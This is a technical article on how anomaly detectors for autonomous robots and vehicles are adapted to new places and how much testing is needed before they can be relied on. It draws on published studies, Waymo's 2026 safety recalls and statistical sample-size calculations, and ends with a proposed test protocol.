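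### Retraining on local data

That retraining would be hard to repeat on a physical vehicle. For the missing rays, Lin, Dutta and colleagues weighted trajectories that ended in a crash four times as heavily as the others, and a real car would have to crash to collect them. The retrained predictor also got worse on parts of the course that the original had handled well, so the team kept both predictors and had the monitor select between them based on the car's recent motion.

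An autoencoder can be retrained on nominal images alone, but someone has to decide which images are nominal. Stocco and Tonella (2020), in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, automated this decision for SelfOracle's variational autoencoder in the Udacity simulator. If the detector raised an alarm while the car was less than 1.5 metres off its line, they treated the alarm as probably false and saved the image for retraining. After retraining, they computed a new threshold. They report far fewer false alarms and no loss of true ones.

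Good lane keeping was a reasonable sign of safety on those tracks because there were no other vehicles, but it would be a poor sign in the corridor, where a robot driving towards a glass door stays centred until it hits the glass. The rule would therefore treat a correct alarm as false and train the autoencoder on the door. Saving the image only after the robot has safely passed the spot would avoid this. The paper's alternative test, low dropout uncertainty in the steering network, has a similar weakness, since the network can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low.

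Retraining can also make a detector forget the old place. In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2021), the same researchers tried to limit this by weighting images according to their reconstruction error, which also avoids enlarging the training set. They warn that a detector can fail to raise true alarms if it copes with more conditions than the driving model does. This could easily happen if developers retrain only the detector, because it would stop flagging the new building although the driving model might still be unable to handle it.

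### Adding a few known anomalies

Outlier exposure adds known anomalies to the training data. Mantegazza and colleagues tried it on their office patrol recordings, with a normalising flow as the detector. Besides fitting the nominal frames, training minimises

max(0, γ + sₙ − sₐ),

where sₙ is the score of a nominal frame, sₐ the score of a known anomalous one, and γ a margin, which they set to 100. If the nominal frame scores 150 and the anomalous one 200, the penalty is 50. It disappears once the gap reaches 100. Unlike a new threshold, this can change the order of the scores, so it might lift the crate above the carpet.

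| Detector | Anomalous frames in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0 | 0.67 |
| Flow | 0 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary two-class classifier | 18,201 | 0.73 |
| Flow with outlier exposure | 64 | 0.75 |
| Flow with outlier exposure | 18,201 | **0.80** |

The improvement levelled off after about 1,000 anomalous frames. The result for 64 frames is encouraging, but the team drew them at random from the whole training collection, so they were much more varied than the roughly 60 frames a designer would get by filming one crate for six seconds.

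Detection improved mostly for the types of anomaly seen in training. It improved only slightly for other types, and only when the training data covered more than six types. Outlier exposure is therefore a good way to deal with hazards that the designer can anticipate, but it gives little protection against others.

Training the flow with the anomalies took about 30 minutes on a desktop graphics card, compared with 20 minutes without them. Training the autoencoder that supplies its embeddings took another 100 minutes, but developers do not need to retrain it when they add anomalies. The study did not test whether anomalies filmed in one building help in another.

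Better image features may reduce the need for known anomalies. *Patch Memory Bank k-NN for Semi-supervised Visual Hazard Detection* (Wozniak and Krzeszowski, 2026) reached an AUROC of 0.81 on indoor robot images by comparing their DINOv2 features with those of normal images only. This is not directly comparable with the 0.80 above, because the dataset was different and an image generator added the hazards. Traces of the editing may have made the hazards easier to detect.

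### Learning while driving

Wild Visual Navigation, the system of Mattamala and colleagues, learns from how well a four-legged robot keeps to its commanded speed while a person steers it. The system scores each patch of ground this way and attaches the score to the same patch in earlier camera images. Training then minimises

Σ (prediction − score)² over ground walked on + Σ (1 − c) × prediction² over everything else,

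where a prediction of 0 means impassable, and c, between 0 and 1, measures how closely a region resembles ground the robot has already crossed. Grass beside the robot's track has a c near 1, so the second term hardly affects it. A tree has a c near 0, so training pushes its prediction towards impassable.

In an Oxford park, predictions were poor after 21 seconds of training, but after two minutes the system accepted dirt and rejected a tree. In a wood, the robot learned from a two-minute demonstration and then reached all eight goals, which the operator had deliberately placed behind trees.

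The team also trained the robot on a park footpath for less than two minutes, switched learning off, and let it follow the path in three runs of 0.5 to 1.4 kilometres. For one run they loosened the settings for what counted as familiar and passable. The robot headed for patches of mud that looked like the path, and a person had to intervene.

In another deployment, a person steered the robot from a laboratory through a corridor and a courtyard to a grassy area in seven minutes. In the corridor, the system marked windows and closed glass doors as impassable, while a map based on shape alone marked them as passable. This result is promising for the corridor robot's glass door, but the evidence consists of snapshots with no count of errors. The system also kept adapting along the way, so the deployment did not test whether an unchanged system would work in a new place.

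Wild Visual Navigation is partly protected against learning hazards as normal, because it counts only ground that the robot has crossed as a positive example. Seeing a crate at the side of the corridor does not teach it that crates are passable. But if the operator walks the robot through a shallow puddle at full speed, the system learns that puddles are passable, even though the next one may be deeper.

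### Asking a person about unfamiliar ground

Unfamiliar ground is often safe. Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Do You Know the Way?*, object that systems such as Wild Visual Navigation can be too cautious because they treat novelty as a sign that ground is impassable. Their remedy is to use novelty as a reason to ask a person:

1. The robot stops when the distance from a new image's embedding to the nearest stored one exceeds μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the nearest-neighbour distances among the stored images.
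2. A person compares two pairs of pixels and marks which of each pair is easier to cross, or that they are equal. One pair is in the new image, and the other usually compares its least familiar pixel with a familiar pixel in an older image. Each answer takes about 1.5 seconds.
3. The system retrains a small network on all the answers so far, which takes about 0.1 seconds and avoids forgetting. The robot then drives on.

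The tests used a simulated wheeled robot in a forest, a warehouse, and a car park by day and night. The table combines results from five navigation tasks, with ten runs each.

| Method | Successful runs out of 50 | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Wild Visual Navigation, no demonstration | 11 | None |
| Wild Visual Navigation | 45 | About 5 minutes of steering beforehand |
| Asking a person, α = 2 | 40 | About 20 to 30 seconds per run |
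| Asking a person, α = 1 | 47 | About 50 to 70 seconds per run |
| Same network, trained beforehand | 50 | 4,858 labelled images |

The difference between 45 and 47 successes is too small to matter. Asking takes less of a person's time on a single trip, although with α = 1 the trips took about twice as long.

The robot also has to ask before the person can help, and it doesn't ask about a hazard that looks familiar. After each answer, the system stores the whole image as familiar, although the person has judged only three of its pixels, so if the image contains two hazards, one may go unlabelled.

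### Hazards in the adaptation data

A hazard that is present during adaptation can become part of what the detector treats as normal. Suppose the robot records 1,000 frames in a new corridor, and its developers set the threshold so that 1% of them, or ten frames, score above it. Unknown to them, a crate appears in 20 of the frames, and these have the 20 highest scores. Ten of the crate frames are then below the threshold, so the detector will later miss about half of the frames that show this crate. In general,

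recall ≈ ε / h,

where ε is the accepted false-alarm rate and h the share of adaptation frames with the hazard, provided h is larger than ε and the hazard outscores everything else. Two seconds in front of the crate reduce recall to 50%, and ten seconds reduce it to 10%.

Retraining does more damage because it lowers the hazard's own score. This is why, after retraining, the monitor of Aslam and colleagues no longer flagged the person lying in the car park. The detector of Wozniak and Krzeszowski, for example, scores each image patch as 1 minus its average similarity to the k most similar stored patches. If the robot has stored k nearly identical views of the crate, the average similarity is close to 1 and the score is close to 0.

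Continuous learning gives a detector more opportunities to learn to ignore hazards. If dirt builds up on the lens over several weeks, each update includes slightly dirtier images, and the detector may never register a change.

A person can review the highest-scoring frames before the developers use the data. This would catch the crate on plain tiles but miss it on the patterned carpet, where its score of 2.5 is lower than about 95% of the nominal scores. A better safeguard follows from Stocco and Tonella's requirement that developers retest a detector after each update. The developers could keep a fixed set of hazard recordings, add recordings of hazards staged in the new place, and reject any update that makes the detector miss more hazards.

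## How much testing is needed before a vehicle can rely on the alarm?

A developer who retests a detector after every update still has to decide how many hazards to include. To support a claim of 95% recall for one kind of hazard, the detector has to catch 59 independent examples without a miss. A claim of fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours requires about 3,000 hours of nominal driving without a false alarm. Several of the tests described earlier included fewer than ten accidents or failed drives.

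### Five detections in nine drives

On the second rover circuit, MarMot's mirror check raised an alarm in five of the nine drives that failed because of changed surroundings. That is a recall of 56%, but a detector with a true recall of 40% or 70% could easily have produced the same count. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with a result. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is

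[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured recall, n the number of drives, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For five detections in nine drives, the interval runs from 0.27 to 0.81. (A more cautious method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives 0.21 to 0.86.) Narrowing the Wilson interval to ten percentage points either way would take more than 90 failed drives.

Small samples weaken comparisons between detectors too. The ensemble caught one of the same nine drives, which gives an interval of 0.02 to 0.44. The best case for MarMot is that it caught that drive and four others. Even then, if the two detectors were equally good, one of them would still catch all four drives on which they differed one time in eight. MarMot's lead on the other circuit also suggests that it is better, but nine drives can't establish that.

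### Tests without a miss

If a detector has a true recall of r, the probability that it catches n independent hazards in a row is rⁿ. For a claim of 95% recall at 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a detector with exactly 95% recall would pass it at most 5% of the time:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

The test therefore needs 59 events. It can also allow for misses, provided the tester decides how many beforehand.

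| Recall to support | Events needed, no misses | Events needed, one miss | Events needed, two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The shortest test, which requires a detector to catch 59 hazards out of 59, often rejects good detectors. A detector with a true recall of 98% has only a 30% chance of passing it, but a 55% chance of passing a test that allows up to two misses in 124 hazards.

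Trying several versions until one passes increases the chance of a lucky pass. If a developer tests five versions that each have 95% recall, using 59 new events for each, the chance that at least one passes is 22%, compared with 5% for a single version.

If false alarms occur at random, at an average of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours of testing without a false alarm. If one false alarm occurs during testing, the total required rises to about 4,740 hours.

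A single robot that patrols for ten hours a day would need 300 days to log the 3,000 hours. But its operator might accept one needless stop per ten-hour day, and 30 hours without a false alarm would support the claim that they are no more frequent than that. The amount of testing needed therefore depends heavily on how much harm a false alarm does.

### Frames, events and conditions

At ten frames a second, the corridor robot can record 59 frames in six seconds while it approaches a single crate. These nearly identical frames are not 59 independent tests. A rough formula for the equivalent number of independent tests is

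n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where n is the total number of frames, m the number of frames per event, and ρ the correlation between results on frames from the same event. Suppose the robot approaches five crates for 12 seconds each and records 600 frames. If ρ is 0.9, they are worth about 5.6 independent tests. Even if ρ is only 0.5, they are worth about ten.

Separate events can also be related. Five crates from one delivery, in the same corridor on the same afternoon, test the alarm under fewer conditions than five different obstacles in five buildings.

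The result also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. If the robot detects 50 crates and nine glass doors without a miss, the 59 detections support 95% recall for that mixture. The nine glass doors alone support a recall of only 72%. Separate claims of 95% for six kinds of hazard would take 354 events, and testing each kind separately with the lights on and off would take 708. Driving for 3,000 hours in summer can't show how many false alarms the low winter sun will cause.

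### What safety standards require

Developers of safety-critical vehicles usually present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe in stated conditions. They work out how each component could contribute to a hazard and use this to set the component's requirements. Hodge and colleagues want the requirements for a detector to be measurable, such as a false-positive rate of X% at a true-positive rate of Y%. They leave X and Y open, which is reasonable because the right values depend on the vehicle and how it responds to an alarm.

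They also object to researchers treating a detector's recall or accuracy as a measure of safety, since a system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards. They recommend independent testing before deployment, and monitoring afterwards for evidence that contradicts the safety case. In their view, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout are not sufficient for most safety-critical uses at runtime, although an ensemble had the best results in the 2024 simulator comparison.

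Three standards are particularly relevant. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when perception software fails to recognise an unusual object. It requires developers to define their own acceptance criteria and validation targets. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the safety case for autonomous products. None of the three appears to set a minimum recall or a maximum false-alarm rate for anomaly detectors, so compliance is not evidence that a detector reaches any particular recall.

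### Waymo's safety recalls in 2026

US manufacturers have to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so there is field evidence of hazards that Waymo's robotaxis missed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described 13 cases in which its robotaxis entered freeway construction zones in April and May.

Six of these were in Phoenix, where the vehicles did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area, where vehicles drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both, so it is unclear whether recognition failed there.

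Other recalls involved hazards that the vehicle had detected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo vehicle detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on, although the water was too deep to cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus but moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In both cases the vehicle responded wrongly, so a better detector would not have prevented the failure.

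The construction-zone and flood reports do not mention a separate anomaly monitor. They show how the whole driving system behaved, so they can't be used to judge any of the detectors described earlier.

Waymo's fixes also did not end the problem. After the Phoenix entries in April, it restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes meant to improve how the vehicles respond to closures. The Bay Area entries followed in May, and the recall in June. Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, counted this as the third time that a quick fix had led to further incidents and a recall, after the floods and the school buses. By 29 June, all Waymo's driverless vehicles had new software meant to help them recognise construction zones better and slow down inside them. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, then reported eight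 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reported that the last three came days after a further software update.

The cause of the autumn incidents is less clear. Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid", which suggests that faulty recognition contributed. However, Wilkins attributes it to California's vehicle regulator while linking to the NHTSA report, and gives no breakdown by incident. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November and had stopped all freeway driving.

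These reports describe at least 24 entries but not how many closures the vehicles handled correctly, so they do not give a success rate. If the vehicles had encountered 10,000 closures, 24 entries would mean a success rate of 99.8%. That would be an excellent score in most of the tests described earlier, but California's regulator judged the driverless freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety.

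The entries were also clustered. The 13 in spring happened on three days, seven of them on 18 May. The vehicles run similar software, so a layout of cones that causes one vehicle to fail will probably cause the next to fail too. Statistically, the 13 entries may be closer to three independent failures.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in autumn. A test that counted only accidents would therefore have recorded no failures in those incidents.

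### Requests for remote help

Robotaxis can request advice from a remote worker when a situation is unclear, so the rate of requests might seem a useful measure of how well they detect trouble. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for this rate in February 2026, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by his office.

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency varies. If nobody answers, an Aurora truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, but the company gave no rate for these stops either. May Mobility argued that the companies' figures are not standardised and could mislead. That is a fair reason not to rank companies, but a company could still publish a clearly defined rate.

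In a reply released by the senator's office, Waymo said that its vehicles may ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests before a worker answers. Many requests are therefore probably false alarms in the sense used here, because the vehicle did not need help.

Waymo's staffing figures put an upper limit on how often staff can answer its vehicles, though the true rate could be far lower. About 70 workers are on duty at any time, and the fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so there are at most about ten seconds of staff time per mile. If each answer took 30 seconds, the vehicles could receive no more than one answer every three miles on average.

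Even an exact request rate would not show how many hazards the vehicles missed. A vehicle that does not recognise a ramp-closure sign will not request help because of it, and Waymo's remote workers do not watch the vehicles continuously. Suppose two fleets each make 100 requests a week, half of them at real hazards. If the first fleet encounters 60 hazards and the second 200, the first has a recall of 83% and the second 25%, although both make requests at the same rate.

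Waymo also reports that its requests per mile have fallen over time. This could mean fewer unnecessary requests, but a detector that missed more hazards would produce the same trend. Rates of safe stops have the same limitation, because a vehicle makes such a stop only after detecting a problem.

A request does not guarantee a safe outcome either. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the vehicle incorrect information.

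### A test protocol

The steps below use the corridor robot as an example, but most of them apply equally to a car.

1. **Set numerical requirements before testing.** The standards appear to leave these to the developer. For the robot, they might be 95% recall for crates and for glass doors, with the alarm at least two metres away, and no more than one needless stop per ten-hour day.

2. **Fix the detector, threshold and response, then give them to independent testers.** The developer then can't keep trying new versions until one passes by luck. The testers should also decide the number of events and permitted misses in advance.

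3. **Stage at least 59 independent events for each kind of hazard and each important condition.** The testers should vary the object, place and day, and count each approach as one event, however many frames it produces. For crates and glass doors, with the lights on and off, this makes 236 events. At ten minutes each, they would take about 40 hours.

4. **Measure false alarms per hour on varied nominal drives.** The number of hours isn't enough on its own. At an assumed average of 20 mph, a fleet the size of Waymo's would drive 3,000 hours in about two and a half hours, mostly in one day's weather. The plan should therefore also set a minimum number of days, places and seasons.

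5. **Search for hazards that triggered no alarm.** Request rates can't reveal these, so the testers need information from outside the vehicle. For a car, they could compare its route with the road authority's list of planned closures. For the robot, people could review a random sample of recordings without an alarm. If they find no missed hazard in 299 independent clips, this supports a claim that fewer than 1% of such clips contain one.

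6. **Let the alarm control the vehicle until the hazard has passed.** A test that ends at the alarm would give full marks to a vehicle that detects a flood and then drives into it. It would also overlook a vehicle that stops for a school bus but moves off too soon. Some runs should include wrong advice from a remote worker, or no answer at all.

7. **Repeat the test with new events after every fix.** The old recordings can show whether the fix works on known cases, but not whether it works on the next unfamiliar closure. Until the new results are in, the vehicle should stay out of the affected conditions. If the old software entered one closure in 400, it would take about 1,200 independent closures without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the new software does better. A few quiet weeks on the road may not include that many.
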